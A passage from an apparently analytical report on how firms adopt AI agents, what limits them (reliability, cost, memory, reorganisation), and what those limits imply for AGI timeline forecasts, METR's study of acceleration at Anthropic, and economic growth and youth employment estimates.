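Suppose both copies get 20 bills in 100 wrong in the first week. If the copy with notes is down to five by week eight and the other is still at 20, the notes are substituting for experience. If the copy with notes gets stuck at 12 in the second week while the clerk keeps improving, that supports Patel's argument. The department should also look at which bills are still wrong. If no written instruction would have prevented those errors, a longer context window is unlikely to help.

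## How firms are adopting agents and what holds them back

Most American businesses do not report using any AI, let alone agents. Between 21 September and 4 October 2026, 24.6% reported using it, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of official survey results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

A survey by McKinsey, another consultancy, gives a very different impression. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI. But the two surveys had different respondents, and "using AI" can mean anything from one employee with a chatbot to hundreds of agents running overnight.

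### From using AI to running agents

The official figures come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating them so that each answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks about AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job adverts counts. Answers from before and after the change aren't comparable, and a chart that joined them would show a sudden, misleading jump in AI use.

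*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, counting firms of all sizes equally. The figure rises to 32% when larger employers are given more weight. By October 2026, the rate was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49, averaged over six surveys.

Workers report more AI use than firms do. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of those workers were probably at firms that reported no use, since not everyone at a firm that uses AI uses it personally.

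None of these figures is about agents. The McKinsey survey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June 2026, did ask about them:

| Use of agents | Organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Smaller organisations |
|---|---|---|
| At scale in at least one business function | 40% | 22% |
| Experiments or pilots only | 33% | 37% |
| None | 27% | 41% |

A year earlier, 27% of respondents from the large organisations had reported agents at scale. The figure for smaller ones hardly changed.

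The 40% includes companies where only one department runs agents at scale. In any single function, such as IT or human resources, at most 12% of respondents reported agents at scale. If every department had a 5% chance of running agents at scale, independently of the others, a company with ten departments would have a 40% chance that at least one did, and a company with five would have a 23% chance. The gap between large and small organisations could therefore arise even if their departments were equally likely to run agents at scale.

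The respondents may also not know how well the agents work, since 44% of those who used AI in their own jobs were top executives.

Many small firms use AI without using agents. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of 2,473 owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs business course. It found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), which concentrates on rural owners, reports that 18% used agents and 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, which would help explain why 86% is so far above the Census figure.

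Running agents at scale also does not necessarily mean that a firm makes money from them. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings to AI, about the same as in 2025, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

### What firms let their agents do

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how they use them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or in a pilot.

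In the survey, 68% of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The agent that checked the chair invoice needed about five steps.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One team's agent, which helps doctors get approval from insurers, looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step but can't skip or add any. This design is closer to what Anthropic calls a workflow than to an agent that chooses its own steps.

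Human review is the most common way to check agents' work. When Pan and colleagues asked how teams evaluated their agents' output, 74% named human review, 52% another AI model and 42% fixed rules (only 31 answered, and they could choose more than one). Some teams combined human and AI review. A model rated its confidence in each result, and experts checked the results with low ratings, plus a random sample of the rest to catch errors the model had rated confidently.

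When asked about their greatest difficulty, 38% of practitioners chose technical performance, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Technical performance here covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work.

The teams got useful work out of unreliable agents by limiting the harm they could do. One agent investigates faults in a company's computer systems and writes a report, but an engineer has to make any repairs. Other teams let agents make changes only in an isolated copy of the system, where software checks the changes before they go live. About half of the deployed agents mainly served their firms' employees, who are more likely than customers to notice a mistake and forgive it.

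Better models didn't always help. Some teams found that instructions they had carefully written for the old model stopped working with the new one, so they kept both models running.

This evidence gives a biased picture of why adoption is slow. The main results cover only deployed agents, so they leave out projects that a legal department stopped. Most respondents were also engineers, who would naturally notice engineering problems. The survey closed in October 2025, and some firms have surely let their agents take more steps since then.

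### Why faster tasks need not make a faster firm

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to develop a piece of software, and an agent makes coding five times as fast. Coding now takes 6% of the original time, but planning, reviewing, testing and meetings still take 70%. The project takes 76% as long as before, so development is 1.32 times as fast. If coding is a share f of the work and becomes s times as fast, then:

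overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time at all, development would be only 1.43 times as fast. The speed-up would fall from 1.32 to 1.16 if code review, which had taken 10% of development time, took twice as long because there was more code to review.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one software company told several hundred engineers to double their productivity within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests. A pull request is a package of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

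AI probably caused only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their cautious estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

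Both 2.09 and 1.46 are above the limit of 1.43 in the coding example. Coding may have taken up more than 30% of these developers' time, and a pull request isn't a finished product. The company had also changed a later stage of the work, code review, which Amdahl's law assumes stays the same. The number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%.

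So the company got past the bottleneck partly by having people check less. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but they reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem, and the reversal rate doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. Careful review may also take longer when AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

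### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work beyond the pull request. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year could have contained many people quietly using AI. This table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

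| What the developer produced | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions of the software) | 1.3 |

The increase in pull requests is fairly close to what He and colleagues found. But a 180% rise in commits led to only a 30% rise in releases.

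To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues used a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimated how easily one can substitute for the other, and the answer was not very easily. If a stage receives x times as much material as before and people put in the same effort, their best-fitting values give:

output = (0.75 × x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

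In Demirer and colleagues' model of software production, doubling the material a stage receives from the previous one raises its output by 43%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 59%. A large gain at the start therefore shrinks at each later stage. The model is highly simplified and was fitted only to autocomplete. It predicts too few pull requests for agents, probably because agents can open pull requests themselves instead of just supplying more code. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards later stages, so the gap between code and releases may narrow.

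Counting releases could understate the gain. A team that publishes a new version every month may keep that schedule after adopting agents but put twice as much into each version. Release counts also leave out software that firms write for their own use. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

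App stores have been getting more new apps since mid-2025, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't found them.

### Jobs made of connected tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which one badly done task lowers the value of all the others. For example, a well-written report is worth little if its figures are wrong. In the model, a product's quality is found by multiplying together the quality of each task, and a worker who hands a task to a machine can spend the time saved on her remaining tasks.

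An agent can improve a product even if it does its task worse than the worker did, because she can spend the time it frees on her other tasks. Suppose she has nine hours for three tasks, the quality of each equals the hours she spends on it, and the quality of the product is the three multiplied together. If she spends three hours on each, the product's quality is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If an agent takes over one task and does it only as well as she could in two hours, she can spend four and a half hours on each of the other two, and the product's quality rises to 2 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 40.5.

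An agent with a quality of 1.3 would bring the total to 26.3, and the firm should not use it. At 1.4 the total would be 28.4, and the firm should hand over the whole task. Agents can therefore improve steadily for years without any firm adopting them, until one more small improvement makes them worth using. Gans and Goldfarb also show that a firm may have to automate several tasks together for any of the automation to be worthwhile.

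Handovers can have a similar effect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a series of steps, in which AI can run neighbouring steps as a chain. If an agent can do the first, second and fourth steps of a job, a person has to take over for the third and then hand the work back. Once the agent can do the third step too, both handovers disappear. A firm that measured only the time saved on that step would underestimate the benefit.

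### How much the three limits explain

If agents were reliable, cheap and able to learn on the job, some of the delay would remain.

Cost seems to hold firms back the least. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 considered running costs negligible compared with the pay of the experts their agents assisted. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 20% of respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Cost appears to limit keen users most. The 6% of respondents who reported the greatest benefits from AI were about three times as likely as the rest to say that cost had restricted the use of coding agents.

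The company that He and colleagues studied put no limit on tokens, and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. At $150 an hour, $856 still buys less than six hours of skilled work.

Reliability explains much more, at least about how firms use the agents they have. It is the obvious reason for the ten-step limits and the human checking. Unreliability also causes some obstacles that seem to be about law or security. A company worries about liability mainly because its agent might be wrong, as Air Canada's chatbot was. Security departments would need fewer restrictions if agents dependably stayed within their instructions.

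Other obstacles would remain even if the models were perfect. Five of the 20 teams in the production study had trouble connecting agents to old computer systems with their own security and compliance rules. In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, so someone had to decide which data each agent could access. New employees need permission too, but firms already have contracts and procedures for them.

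Memory is harder to assess, because none of these surveys measured it separately. Some indirect evidence comes from the software company, where AI raised output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the second figure could be due to chance. Prices, managers and company rules were the same for both. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, and agents lack that knowledge. But newer code also uses more modern technology, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

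Failing to reorganise work around AI may also hold firms back. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers in McKinsey's survey had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But there were only 92 high performers, and a company already making money from AI has more reason to reorganise around it. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the finding is consistent with how bottlenecks work, since a firm that speeds up one task and leaves everything else alone should expect little change in its earnings.

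Reliability, cost and memory are least convincing as reasons why three-quarters of American businesses reported using no AI. A chatbot that drafts letters is cheap, and its user can read each letter before sending it. Those businesses may have no suitable work for AI, or nobody who knows how to start using it.

### The dispute over slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability research, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that important technologies spread slowly because people and institutions take time to change. Electricity is their best-known example. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

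Patel thinks people use slow diffusion as an excuse for what the models can't do. He argues that a truly human-like AI worker would spread faster than human employees do. It could read all of a company's documents in minutes, and a firm could copy a good one instead of taking a chance on another applicant. Firms already hire people despite the trouble, so he thinks they would hire such an AI too.

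Dario Amodei took a position between these views when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies but not instantly, since large companies must put new tools through legal and security checks. He also said that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached $9–10 billion in 2025. Revenue shows that customers are buying, but it doesn't show whether they profit, and a few heavy users can make it grow quickly by spending much more.

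Coding agents have spread quickly, which suggests that adoption is not slow everywhere. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90% in little more than a year. By early 2026, a year after Claude Code's release, more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub carried its signature. That figure excludes any of its work that developers submitted under their own names.

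Ordinary businesses are moving more slowly, but they no longer fall short of their own plans. In 2023, they expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that during the winter and spring of 2025–26, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By October, more than 23% were using it.

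Coding is a poor test of which theory is right, because both predict that firms would adopt agents for coding first. Automated tests catch many of an agent's mistakes, and the project's files contain much of the information the agent needs. A programmer can also often start using an agent before the rest of the company reorganises.

Developers' gains after they adopt the tools are more revealing. Gains that grow as people learn to use the same agents better would favour Narayanan and Kapoor, while gains that arrive with better models would favour Patel. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. The continued rise may reflect learning, but the models were also improving during those months. The researchers tried to separate the two effects using the dates of model releases. An invented release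 date, tested as a check, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they couldn't credit the gains to particular models.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang offer better evidence from developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains fell back and levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same for months, showed no later rise. For programmers, better models seem to have mattered more than practice. But people who try a new tool in its first three weeks need little persuading, so they may be the least likely to show the effects of slow diffusion.

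## What the limits do to forecasts of timing and economic effect

Many forecasts of AGI extend a benchmark trend into the future. If agents do worse at real work than on the benchmark, AGI will arrive later than forecast. How much later depends on the size of the gap and how fast agents are improving.

### From a gap to a delay

Suppose the length of task that agents can handle doubles every d months on a benchmark, and that it is always R times shorter in real work. Agents will then reach any given length in real work later than on the benchmark by:

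delay = d × log2(R)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to close the gap. Naam's ratio for OpenAI was 33, so about five doublings are needed. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is about 18 months. At seven months, METR's original estimate for the years since 2019, it is 35 months. Growth could slow to that pace again if much of the recent speed came from companies spending a rising share of their computing on reinforcement learning, since that share can't rise forever.

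Even a large gap causes only a short delay while growth is exponential. Naam accepts this and points out that a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings.

The gap may also be much smaller than 33. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, puts it at a factor of two or three for randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, which would mean a delay of only four to six months. Redwood also found the opposite gap on big programming jobs that are easy to check, where agents' 50% horizon seemed to be about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. By the same formula, agents would reach a given length on those jobs about 16 months early.

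Requiring higher reliability delays adoption by an amount that can be estimated. Under Ord's half-life model, the 99% horizon is about 22 times shorter than the 80% horizon, so a firm that insists on 99% has to wait 16 months longer than one that accepts 80%. Memory limits can't be converted into a delay in this way. If an agent stops learning about a client after the first week, a longer horizon may not help.

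### When the gap is growing

The formula assumes that R stays the same. Naam thinks the gap is widening, while Redwood thinks it isn't growing rapidly. Both may be right, because Naam looks at 80% success and Redwood mostly discusses 50%. OpenAI's figures showed much slower growth at 80% than at 50%.

The disagreement matters more than the present size of the gap. Take Naam's figures for OpenAI, an 80% horizon of about nine hours on benchmarks and 16 minutes in real work, and ask when agents will manage a working month, or about 167 hours:

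| Assumption about the 80% horizon | Wait for a working month |
|---|---|
| Real work matches the benchmark | 15 months |
| Real work stays 33 times shorter | 33 months |
| Real-work horizon doubles every 7.2 months, half as fast as the benchmark | 67 months |
| Real-work horizon doubles every 23 months | 18 years |

The last row extends the rise that OpenAI's published success rates implied, from 13 minutes in March 2026 to 16 minutes in October. It isn't a reliable forecast, because a success rate two percentage points lower on the longer October tasks would cut the wait to less than six years.

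### How AI Futures gets its dates

The best-known forecasts based on horizons come from the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then its own development during 2027.

Its forecasting model estimates when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The forecasters estimate what horizon such an AI would need, how fast horizons are doubling, and whether the doubling will speed up.

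Much of this forecasting is judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. At the new doubling time, the change in horizon alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

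By August the group was unhappy with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it wasn't clear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 in August, that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one would double every five months. On those estimates, uplift minus one would take 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, to go from 1 to 19, which gives May 2028.

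Uplift is closer to what the forecasters want to know, but harder to measure. An Anthropic staff survey suggested an uplift of 4, while a METR experiment found one between 1.04 and 1.2. The METR result was probably biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

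Kokotajlo's own forecasts moved a long way within a year:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The December forecast was itself later than the one before it. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Kokotajlo explained then that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

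Other forecasters have also been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff writes that their forecast for the end of 2026 already seemed too low a few months into the year. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no large deliberate slowdown in development, although the group thinks one is urgently needed. The biggest reason for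 the change in their forecasts was a METR study of Anthropic.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published the study on 5 November 2026. At Anthropic's invitation, METR's researchers examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and they interviewed staff about 15 times. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason.

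METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to passages Zvi quotes, the company's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased Anthropic models.

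METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

How much AI helps is harder to establish than how fast the models are improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

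OpenAI used a better question. It asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its size, that answer would mean agents made the remaining members about 1.7 times as productive. A twelvefold gain would justify giving up 92% of the team. The two companies may differ, and people value colleagues for more than three months of output. Still, the gap suggests that people report smaller gains when they have to imagine giving something up for them.

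Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that redacting them made METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although the companies give it free use of their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

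According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. This conflicts with METR's conclusions less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only one input, training compute. A company that hired more researchers, bought more data and ran more experiments would also speed up, even if its AI didn't help. METR saw headcount figures and may have allowed for this, but readers can't check that from the public version of the report.

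METR cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look better by comparison. Its index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, and agents have improved most on tasks of that kind.

Acceleration can also come from a new technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI's progress seems to have accelerated less than Anthropic's recently. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for leading models since late 2024. Epoch's period comes after reasoning models had already raised the pace,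 so the comparison with Anthropic's 1.9 isn't exact. But the difference would probably be bigger if AI assistance had nearly doubled the pace of progress at every leading company.

The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real. The 80% figure, on which a great deal now depends, is an informed guess by outsiders who have seen better evidence than any others.

### What the forecast takes from the study

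Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures from their model that matched the 1.7 estimate, and got a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

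The agreement between these methods on a date is less reassuring than it would normally be, because most of them draw on METR's conclusions or on Anthropic's own data. An error in either could move many of the dates together. If progress is 1.3 times the old pace, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Zvi.

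AI companies are also where the limits on agents matter least. Their researchers can check many results by running an experiment, they have enormous computing budgets, and the people reviewing the agents' work are experts in how agents fail. A Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore arrive well before an ordinary firm could let an agent handle its invoices unsupervised.

### Different dates for different things

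The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives the experts' median date for AGI as 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047. The experts' median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, which implies a chance of about 40% by 2050.

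As of late July 2026, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

These forecasts are about different things. For weakly general AI, Metaculus requires a system that can hold a convincing conversation, do well on a university entrance exam and learn an old video game. Its stronger version also requires the system to assemble a model car from the instructions, so an AI without a capable robot would fail. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Falling short in a single occupation could delay meeting that definition for years, even if AI had long since taken over research.

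One person could therefore expect an AI researcher in 2028 and the Institute's AGI in 2045 without contradiction. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, thinks the term "AGI" has lost much of its meaning now that systems are fairly general, according to Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*.

Definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. AI Futures gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, a milestone very close to the Institute's definition. The Institute's experts gave a median more than 20 years later. Part of the difference arises because the experts answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's study came out. AI Futures also assumes no deliberate slowdown, while the experts were forecasting a world in which governments and companies might choose one.

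The rest is a real disagreement about what happens after AI can do AI research. AI Futures expects that AI to find ways around the remaining limits within months. Someone who thinks agents have to learn most jobs from slow, messy experience at work would expect this to take much longer.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known estimate of a small economic effect, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It relies on a standard result in economics, which says that when technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in productivity is approximately:

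productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu took one estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy's output, and another that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested an average saving of 27% on labour costs. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so he reduced this to a saving of 14.4% on total costs. The productivity gain is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66% over the decade.

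Reliability and running costs affect both numbers in the formula. In the example of the supplier's quarterly account, the agent saved 47% when it succeeded 80% of the time. At a 50% success rate, it cost more than the bookkeeper, so a sensible firm would keep the bookkeeper and the task would drop out of the affected share. Poor memory reduces that share too, since firms won't hand over tasks that depend on long experience.

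The estimate therefore depends heavily on how good agents become. If firms automated three times as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be about 4% instead of 0.66%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result.

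Acemoglu's inputs came from chatbots and earlier systems rather than from agents that work for hours, so his estimate of 0.66% is probably too low for the AI of late 2026. His formula also covers only savings on existing tasks. It leaves out new products and any effect of AI on the pace of research, which advocates of fast growth expect to matter most. However, the evidence on firms is more consistent with a small effect like the one he estimates, since most of McKinsey's respondents attributed no earnings to AI.

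### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Stanford economist Charles Jones says he thinks AI could eventually transform the economy, but he expects "weak links" to slow that change. Production depends on many interdependent tasks, so the tasks that haven't improved hold back the ones that have.

How much they do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one thing can replace another. Suppose an economy has two equally weighted tasks, designing medicines and testing them on patients, with an elasticity of 0.5. If A and B are the amounts of each task compared with today, output compared with today is:

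output = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

With ten times as many designs and the same amount of testing, output rises by a factor of 1.82. Even with unlimited designs, output only doubles, because somebody still has to run the trials.

If AI provides unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by 1 / (1 − s), which is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. Unlimited output of tasks that make up 2% of the economy would make it about 2% bigger, but automating 90% would multiply output by ten, and 99% by a hundred. Automating the last tasks adds far more output than automating the first, so weak links don't imply that the effects of AI will always be small.

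People can also move to the tasks that limit output. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, concluded from this that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Colleagues at METR disagreed with him.

The weak-links formula shows why both positions are reasonable. Suppose coding and everything else each count for half of a researcher's job. If she produces eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, her output rises by a factor of only 1.78. But if agents also cut the share of her time spent coding from half to a sixth, she can do about 1.7 times as much of everything else, and her output rises by a factor of about 2.8. The assumption about quality is more doubtful, given how little of the extra code on GitHub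 turned into released software.

### The case for much faster growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu present the opposite case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They define explosive growth as roughly 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. An economy growing that fast doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

Their argument is that an economy can build more machines as it gets richer but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI could do all the work that people do, the economy could add workers by building chips, and the extra output would pay for more chips. Some of the new workers would do research, and better technology would make all of them more productive, so each round of growth would make the next one larger.

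Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and find most unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it isn't justified.

This conclusion is compatible with the weak-links argument, because the two mainly concern different stages of automation. Suppose AI can do an unlimited amount of half of all tasks after ten years, and of 90% after 20. By Jones's formula, automation alone makes the economy grow by about 7% a year in the first decade and 17% in the second. If automation stops at half, growth returns to normal. These rates are unrealistically high, since no task becomes unlimited, but they show that growth can accelerate as the weak links disappear. Whether they will disappear depends on reliability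 and physical work, and it isn't clear that either will soon stop being a limit.

Most economists expect much milder effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), another survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, economists' median forecast was US growth of around 2.5% a year. Even in a scenario where AI overtakes people at many kinds of work by 2030, they expected growth of only about 3.5% in the late 2040s. So most of them seem to think weak links or slow adoption would limit growth, even with very capable AI.

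AI companies' revenues are growing far faster than that. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. Growth like this can't last, because revenue of $100 billion growing eightfold a year would exceed the US economy in under three years. Some of the revenue is money that firms would otherwise have spent on other software or on wages.

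### Young workers

If agents are replacing people, the effect should appear first in jobs such as junior office work, where AI can do much of the work and someone else can easily catch mistakes.

*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, tracks employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It finds no general loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations was 19% below that of their peers.

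The 19% is a relative gap. If employment rose from 100 to 110 among peers and fell from 100 to 89 among exposed young workers, the gap would be 19%, although the exposed group's employment fell by only 11%. Firms can also produce such a gap by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone.

Remote work could also explain why firms hire fewer juniors in the jobs most exposed to AI. Those jobs are mostly done on a computer, so they are also the easiest to do from home, and juniors learn a lot from the people sitting near them. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large company who shared a building with all their teammates received 22% more feedback on their code than those with distant teammates. Most of this advantage vanished when the offices closed in the pandemic. A firm whose staff work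 from home may therefore find beginners slower and more expensive to train and hire experienced people instead, which would look very much like the effect of AI.

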